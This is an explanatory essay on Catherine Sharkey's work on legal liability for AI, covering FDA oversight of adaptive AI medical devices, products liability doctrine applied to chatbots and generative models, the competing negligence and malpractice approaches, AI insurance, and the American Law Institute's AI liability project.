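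In the same interview, Sharkey said that studying how agencies use AI would show how to regulate it elsewhere. In a Jotwell review of Sharkey's later work on liability, Ifeoma Ajunwa thought that this close view of government systems gave her proposals credibility. The FDA was the most important agency for those proposals. It uses AI and also decides whether companies may sell medical devices that contain it.

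### 23andMe and the cost of waiting

Sharkey had already studied how the FDA handles a new technology. Her 2019 article on direct-to-consumer genetic testing covered companies such as 23andMe, whose customers send in a saliva sample and learn about their genetic health risks without seeing a doctor. The FDA left these tests alone at first. Some people considered the results information, and therefore part of the practice of medicine, which the FDA does not regulate.

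In 2010 the FDA told 23andMe that its tests were medical devices and needed approval. The company was slow to communicate, and in 2013 the FDA ordered it to stop marketing the tests. In 2017 the FDA allowed the company to sell tests for certain conditions. By then 23andMe had built a large private database of genetic information.

In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) treats the episode as a warning against regulating late. While the FDA hesitated, the company gained an advantage over later entrants to the market. She expects the same problem with AI, which also depends on large amounts of data, and wants the FDA to see itself as regulating medical information as well as safety.

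The example is weaker than it looked in 2019, because the database did not keep 23andMe from filing for bankruptcy in March 2025. But the bankruptcy raised the question of who would get millions of people's genetic data, which supports Sharkey's view that a regulator should pay attention to the information a company collects.

### Devices that change after sale

A company that develops software to read brain scans and alert doctors to possible strokes has three routes to market. High-risk software needs premarket approval, as the catheter in *Riegel* did. Software substantially similar to a device already on sale can go through the quicker equivalence review, called 510(k) clearance. If the software is new but poses only a low to moderate risk, the FDA can admit it through de novo classification.

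The FDA first granted premarket approval to an AI device in 1995. The device, PAPNET, helped laboratories recheck cervical smears that had come back negative. In 2018 IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes, went through the FDA's de novo route and became the first autonomous AI diagnostic device on the market.

At first the agency accepted only locked algorithms. If locked, the stroke software keeps the same code however many scans it reads, and the same scan always produces the same result. An adaptive algorithm changes as it takes in new data. It may get better or worse at reading scans from a particular hospital, but either way it is no longer quite the product the FDA reviewed. Cohen (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, calls this the "update problem". A regulator can authorize only the version it has seen and give up much of the benefit of machine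 learning, or authorize a product whose later behaviour it has not seen.

The FDA acknowledged in 2019 that it had not designed its traditional approach for adaptive AI. Its main answer is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorized in December 2022 and the FDA set out in draft guidance in April 2023. The stroke company might state in its application that it will retrain the software every three months on scans from newly added hospitals. It would describe how it will test each version and the results required for release. It would also have to assess the benefits and risks of the planned changes and say how it will reduce those risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release updates that follow the plan without a new application. If it wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would have to go back to the FDA.

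The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. A month later it published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. The agency had authorized 692 AI devices by October 2023, none of them based on a large language model, and its list passed 1,200 in July 2025. Most of the devices read medical images, and radiology accounted for 87 percent of those authorized in 2022.

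### Watching devices after sale

A change control plan still puts most of the FDA's effort before the sale. Sharkey wants the agency to move effort and money to postmarket surveillance, the monitoring of how a product performs once patients are using it. She compares AI with drugs. Even after three phases of clinical trials, the FDA knows relatively little about how a drug will affect the much larger and more varied population that will take it. It likewise knows relatively little about how the stroke software will perform in hospitals with older scanners or different patients, and an adaptive version keeps changing after it reaches them.

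She first set out this argument at length with Kevin Fodouop, in a reply to Mason Marks. Marks's *Automating FDA Regulation* (2022) examined the FDA's own use of computer models and simulated clinical trials. He accepted that simulations could spare volunteers some risk, but argued that they lower the standards for safety and effectiveness and may reduce public trust in the agency. He added that bias in a model might favour speed over safety and fairness.

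In *AI and the Regulatory Paradigm Shift at the FDA*, Sharkey and Fodouop (2022) answered that Marks had looked only at the dangers. They pointed to pilot projects in which the FDA used language-processing software to analyse reports of side effects from drugs already on sale. The reports are free text, so one doctor may write "confused" where another writes "disoriented". Software can group similar reports and reveal a pattern sooner. They also described the FDA's efforts to collect structured data for particular purposes, and concluded that the agency was becoming an "information agency".

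This answers only part of Marks's objection. Better analysis of side effects after a drug goes on sale does not show that a simulated trial tested it adequately beforehand. His concern about transparency has also become more pressing. The FDA now uses AI to review applications, plan inspections and write to companies about enforcement, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). The law firm advises companies to check the agency's letters for AI-generated reasoning. This also affects Sharkey's approach to preemption, because she asks judges to rely on the record of the FDA's review. If software wrote part of that record, a judge would need to know whether anyone at the agency had weighed the risk.

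Evidence also suggests that the FDA is not ready for the shift. Cohen (2025) examined the agency's main database of device problems for about 950 AI devices it approved from 2010 through 2023, and found the system insufficient to assess their safety and effectiveness. One likely reason is that a doctor who misses a stroke may never learn that the software should have caught it, and so does not report the failure.

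Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, would keep the review before sale and add inspections of devices whose consistency is in doubt. It cites Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who has said the agency cannot oversee AI after sale without help from the private sector. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the growing burden of surveillance on companies will favour large, established device makers. Sharkey saw 23andMe gain the same advantage from a lack of regulation.

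Kim (2026) argues that regulating medical AI as a device is a critical error, partly because machine learning is incompatible with a system that relies on equivalence between products. Two stroke programs can score the same on a test and still fail on different patients. Sharkey also thinks the FDA learns little about safety when it clears products by equivalence, but she would keep the existing system and supplement it.

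These criticisms are mainly about timing. Few of the critics deny that someone should monitor AI devices in use. The danger is that the FDA will relax its premarket review while its monitoring is still too weak to catch the problems that review misses.

### Why lighter review leaves room for lawsuits

Sharkey wants products liability to cover that period. *Riegel* left makers of devices with 510(k) clearance open to suits, and her agency reference model would let a claim proceed whenever the FDA has not weighed the risk behind it. She concludes in her 2024 essay that more claims should survive as the FDA moves towards lighter review of AI devices.

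Suppose the stroke company retrains its software within its approved plan, the new version begins to miss strokes in patients with metal implants, and one of those patients sues. The FDA reviewed the company's method for making updates, but it never examined this version and had no evidence about implants. Under Sharkey's model the case goes ahead, because a jury would not be repeating the agency's analysis.

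The prospect of such a suit also gives the company a reason to look for failures and report them to the FDA, because the company gains a defence once the agency has weighed the risk. Sharkey calls this effect information-forcing. It would partly make up for the gaps in the FDA's database.

Courts may not go as far as Sharkey does. If the software had premarket approval, the company could argue that the plan was part of what the FDA approved, and that the device statute protects every version that complies with the plan. *Riegel* rested on the text of that statute, so a judge could accept the argument without asking whether anyone at the FDA had thought about implants. The company would have a weaker case if its software had 510(k) clearance, as most AI devices do. The patient would still have to prove what went wrong, perhaps long after the company had replaced the version that missed her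 stroke.

Some companies already expect to be held responsible. The maker of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance and covers the liability of doctors who use its device. Sharkey finds it curious that the company chose the kind of insurance doctors buy, because she would treat its software as a product.

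## Liability for harm caused by AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Sharkey extended her argument from medical devices to AI in general. No agency like the FDA reviews most AI products before companies sell them. She proposed that people injured by these products sue under products liability law, partly because their lawsuits would give a future regulator the information it needs.

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a student killed in a terrorist attack in Paris sued over YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. Google relied on Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from claims over what their users post. Google's lawyer told the Supreme Court that she was not worried about defamation claims but was worried about products liability claims over design choices. Sharkey thought this was the most telling moment of the oral argument. Plaintiffs had filed 186 federal complaints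 involving major social media platforms since 2016, 179 of them in the 12 months before March 2023.

### Lawsuits before regulation

Sharkey's argument starts with how little regulators know about a new technology. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2023 that the leading developers of large language models wanted regulation but had no good suggestions for how to do it. A regulator who writes detailed rules at that stage may block useful products and miss the real dangers. If everyone waits, companies sell the products and nobody is held responsible for the injuries they cause.

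Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for home repairs, which no agency has reviewed. Several users follow its wiring advice and get electric shocks. One sues, and the company has to hand over complaint records showing that the assistant often confuses two kinds of circuit. The company pays damages and adds a warning. A competitor goes further and blocks questions about wiring. After a few years, a regulator can see which remedy worked and require it of everyone.

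Lawsuits and regulation then operate together. Under Sharkey's agency reference model, users could no longer sue over the wiring risk once the regulator had weighed it, but they could still sue over dangerous advice about gas boilers, which the regulator had never considered. The regulator would learn about this new risk from their suits.

Her historical example is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. When the practice was new, nobody knew how much it would contaminate groundwater. Thomas Merrill, a law professor who commented on her essay, thought the American habit of trying a technology first had worked better for fracking than European caution, since many of the feared harms never occurred. That makes fracking a convenient example, because lawsuits work less well when a technology does serious damage before anyone can sue, or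 when victims cannot tell what injured them.

In Jotwell, Ifeoma Ajunwa praised the proposal as a temporary solution, but feared that companies would "break things and pay damages later". She also doubted that products liability would compensate people for harm to their reputations, which is hard to quantify. Sharkey's warning about 23andMe shows that she wanted regulators to be involved during this period, but she gave them a smaller initial role than Ajunwa's concern seems to require.

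### AI that learns and users who shape its output

Sharkey rejects the criticism that products liability cannot handle AI because AI keeps learning after the sale. She argues that the law already deals with products whose risks emerge late. Drug manufacturers must revise a label when reasonable evidence links the drug to a serious hazard, and the FDA, with some 11,000 drugs on the market, relies on manufacturers to watch for such hazards. Makers of other products can also have a duty to warn after the sale if they know, or should know, of a substantial risk. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an essay for the website Lawfare, Sharkey concludes that a developer that tests its model before release still cannot ignore what happens once people use it.

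This answer is arguably stronger for AI than for drugs. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once, but a drug company cannot alter pills that patients have already taken home.

Generative AI raises a different problem because its users help produce the output that causes harm. Sharkey would have courts ask whether the user or the developer could have prevented the harm more cheaply, rather than trace each output to one party.

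She compares the problem with *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court required manufacturers of equipment such as turbines to warn sailors about asbestos parts supplied by other companies. She likens an image generator to the turbine and child sexual abuse material to the asbestos. If the generator's maker learns that users are training it further on such material to produce deepfakes of children, the maker may have a duty to warn or to build safeguards.

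The Court's conditions weaken the comparison. A manufacturer has this duty to warn only if its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger. The turbines required the added parts, but an image generator works without abusive images. People who train it on such images know what they are doing, so warning them would protect nobody.

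Sharkey states the rule more broadly, so that it covers later activity the manufacturer had reason to expect. The Court rejected a test based on foreseeability alone, because manufacturers can foresee too many uses of their products. It also decided the case under federal maritime law, which gives sailors special protection, and declined to set a rule for cases on land. Sharkey's other 2024 essay describes the Court as confronting state tort law, but state courts are free to decide differently.

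Her case for safeguards does not depend on *DeVries*. A victim could also argue that the generator is defectively designed because a filter would have blocked the images at a reasonable cost. Sharkey also argues that developers of foundation models, general models that other companies build products on, may be liable for supplying a defective component. California's highest court applies strict liability to component suppliers, partly because they may be in the best position to make the product safe.

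The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a later suit close to her example, which a plaintiff named St. Clair brought over deepfake images.

### When AI counts as a product

None of this helps a plaintiff if AI is not a product. Courts have traditionally asked whether the thing that caused the harm is tangible, and whether the defendant sold a product or performed a service. A person injured by a service normally has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

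Information fits these categories badly. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their products liability claim because the book's contents were ideas and expression. Earlier cases had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court said the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a chart. Sharkey points out that someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and asks whether products liability should depend on such a comparison.

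Sharkey would let a claim proceed if it arises from something that exposes society to "risks of grave, widespread harm". She traces this approach through the history of products liability. Before *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a driver injured by a defective car usually could not sue the manufacturer, because only the dealer had a contract with it. The court in that case dropped the contract requirement as cars exposed many more people to danger. Mass production later led courts to adopt strict liability. She thinks AI calls for a similar change, since the same code reaches millions of people.

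She finds support in cases that depended on how widely the defendant sold something. A federal appeals court treated navigation charts as products because the publisher mass-produced them without tailoring them to the buyer. An Ohio court did not treat a one-of-a-kind swimming pool as a product, because its builder could not spread the cost of accidents over many sales. By this reasoning, the standard version of ChatGPT resembles a product, while an AI agent trained on one law firm's documents to imitate its work may be closer to a service.

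Sharkey does not say how many people must be at risk, or how serious the risk must be. The distinction between standard and custom software is also hard to apply when one model gives every user different answers. A California state court used similar reasoning when it held that social media platforms were not products, because users did not all experience the common algorithm in the same way. A federal court in California, handling parallel cases, instead examined each feature separately and allowed several claims, including those over missing parental controls and screen-time limits.

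An early ruling on chatbots took an approach similar to the federal court's. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue products liability claims against Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. That distinction could still rule out a products liability claim by someone who eats a poisonous mushroom on a chatbot's advice, because the harm comes from the words. Sharkey's test would not rule out the claim for that reason.

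Her Lawfare essay ends by suggesting that courts could avoid the question of classification and identify the cheapest cost avoider instead. She cites *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a pedestrian hit by a driver blamed the Lyft app for making drivers look away from the road. A Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

### Negligence and malpractice as alternatives

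Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argued in 2018 that courts should judge an autonomous computer by the negligence standard they apply to people. If a self-driving car hit a cyclist, the court would ask whether the car drove as a reasonable person would have. Abbott thought strict products liability would be easier to establish and would discourage companies from introducing machines that might one day be ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers.

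Sharkey replies that most courts judge a product's design by the risk-utility test, which resembles negligence and is not truly strict liability. She also thinks products liability gives companies more reason to improve a machine that already drives better than people do. Suppose a software change costing $5 per car would prevent ten crashes across a million cars, each causing $1 million of harm. The manufacturer would spend $5 million to avoid $10 million of harm, so the cars may be defective without the change even if no human driver could have avoided the crashes. Comparing the car with a reasonable person would miss this. Abbott also wants manufacturers to weigh the cost of improvements, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

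Bryan Choi prefers professional malpractice law, which courts apply to doctors, to products liability. He argues that designing AI is socially valuable work, but that it requires judgments that can cause harm and on which experts can reasonably differ. He criticizes products liability for treating an AI system as a separate object and paying too little attention to the people who made it.

Sharkey answers that a plaintiff in a products case can use evidence of how developers cleaned the training data, chose the model's settings and tested the result. This answers Choi's point about evidence but does not settle which standard should apply. A doctor who follows accepted medical practice usually has a good defence to a malpractice claim, whereas a manufacturer that follows industry practice can still lose if a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. AI changes so quickly that developers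 may not have settled practices worth deferring to, which favours Sharkey's position.

She has an unexpected ally in Benjamin Zipursky, who had opposed her view that tort law is mainly about prevention. In 2023, he and Chinmayi Sharma argued for products liability in software security because it depends on whether the software is defective, not merely on whether its maker followed industry practice. Jim Dempsey objected that courts would develop the law too slowly and inconsistently to deal with urgent cybersecurity threats. Sharkey thought both sides had overlooked how lawsuits produce information, but this does not answer Dempsey's concern about speed.

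### Different rules for different uses

Kenneth Abraham and Sharkey posted *Untangling AI Liability* in February 2026, and the *California Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027. In the article, they turn from defending one body of law to deciding which law should apply in which situations.

Abraham and Sharkey argue that much of tort law judges conduct or a product by an objective standard, so a plaintiff does not need to show what went on inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, a jury can decide that this was unreasonable driving, or that a safer design was available, without reconstructing the car's computations. Their argument responds to the many scholars who have seen AI's opacity, the "black box" problem, as the chief obstacle to liability, because a plaintiff may seem unable to prove fault if nobody can explain why a model did something.

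They extend the argument to intentional torts such as invasion of privacy and defamation, but only where liability does not depend on anyone's state of mind. This limit matters in defamation because a public official who sues over a false statement must normally prove that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot made the statement, a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. A safer design may also be hard to identify when engineers do not know why the existing one failed.

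Abraham and Sharkey think choosing between one liability rule and many is a greater difficulty than AI's opacity. Over centuries, tort law moved from highly diverse rules towards more uniform standards of care. They think AI requires the opposite shift, with negligence, products liability, strict liability and legislation each governing some uses or kinds of harm. They expect it will usually prove unworkable to treat all AI as a product, to treat it all as a service, or to give it all immunity like that under Section 230.

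This is less of a retreat than it may seem from Sharkey's 2024 position that the massive scale on which AI can cause harm justifies classifying it as a product. She had already made an exception for custom-built systems and had never said that every injury involving AI should lead to a products liability claim. Her treatment of the alternatives has changed more. In 2024 she answered supporters of negligence by arguing that products liability could serve the same purpose. Now she and Abraham assign some cases to negligence, a partial concession to Abbott and Choi.

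The new position is more realistic, because a self-driving car and a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime have little in common beyond the technology. But it brings back the problem of classification that Sharkey had hoped to avoid by looking for the cheapest cost avoider. A company that offers the same model as a chatbot, a coding tool and part of a car could face several rules, and lawyers would argue over which one applied before anyone addressed the injury. Abraham and Sharkey leave open whether tort law can manage such variety.

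The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would make the law more uniform by creating a federal products liability law for AI developers, including claims for design defects. State laws could still differ because, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the act would displace only state laws that conflict with it and would allow states to give stronger protection.

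### Insurance for AI harms

Abraham and Sharkey also extend their earlier argument about insurance to AI. In her 2024 essay, Sharkey explained how insurance might make AI safer. An insurer that covers many developers sees claims against all of them and can learn which precautions work. It then has a reason to advise its customers and charge less to those that follow the advice.

Such a market may take time to develop, as cyber insurance did. At first few companies wanted coverage for data breaches, because most assumed that tort law did not make them liable for purely financial losses. Some courts then began to impose duties to protect data. Insurers first offered cyber coverage as an optional addition to ordinary policies and later sold it separately. Cyber premiums grew by 61 percent in 2021. Insurers invest in a new kind of policy only when they expect enough demand, so their coaching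 is unlikely to help much with the earliest AI harms.

Mark Geistfeld, Sharkey's colleague at NYU, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that theorists who favour strict liability for all companies that sell AI ignore how much this would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. Those theorists reason that AI's opacity makes negligence and defects hard to prove, and that the companies can insure themselves. Geistfeld's objection supports using strict liability selectively, as Abraham and Sharkey propose, but it also means they would have to justify the cost for each use they choose.

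### The American Law Institute's project

Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale are drafting the American Law Institute's principles on civil liability for AI, a project the institute's council approved in October 2024. Geistfeld said at the time that courts had not yet decided enough cases for a restatement, according to NYU Law's *Mark Geistfeld named as Reporter for ALI’s new Principles of the Law*. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It therefore leaves out the defamation and privacy claims that Abraham and Sharkey discuss.

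Sharkey's fellow advisers on the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include Choi, Goldberg and Zipursky, along with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Carolyn Kuhl, the California judge who held that social media platforms were not products, is also an adviser. Abraham and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who let similar claims proceed, belong to the larger group of members who comment on drafts.

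The American Law Institute's project is still at an early stage. Members did not vote on any part of it at their annual meeting in May 2026, according to the institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). The institute scheduled a meeting for October 30, 2026, for advisers and other members to discuss a preliminary draft. Only participants and the council can see such drafts. A draft becomes the institute's position once members approve it at an annual meeting, so judges cannot cite these principles as its position before 2027.

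In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models. He argues that negligence can cover conduct that products liability may miss. For example, a developer that has sold no defective product might still injure people through a model it uses only internally, or fail to stop thieves from copying a model.

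Ramakrishnan also doubts that liability alone can govern the most advanced AI. Society depends on developers to discover and disclose many of the technology's risks, but a developer that investigates a danger may create evidence for a future plaintiff. The threat of lawsuits can therefore discourage the research that regulators need. He wants the government or independent experts to have the power to investigate these systems and reduce their risks before they cause harm.

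This directly challenges Sharkey's claim that liability is information-forcing. A medical device company may gain a defence by disclosing a risk to the FDA, but the developer of a general chatbot has no such agency. The developer can still gain from finding a danger early, because fixing it prevents injuries and claims. But if the danger is hard to fix, or victims are unlikely to trace their injuries to the model, the developer may do better not to look.
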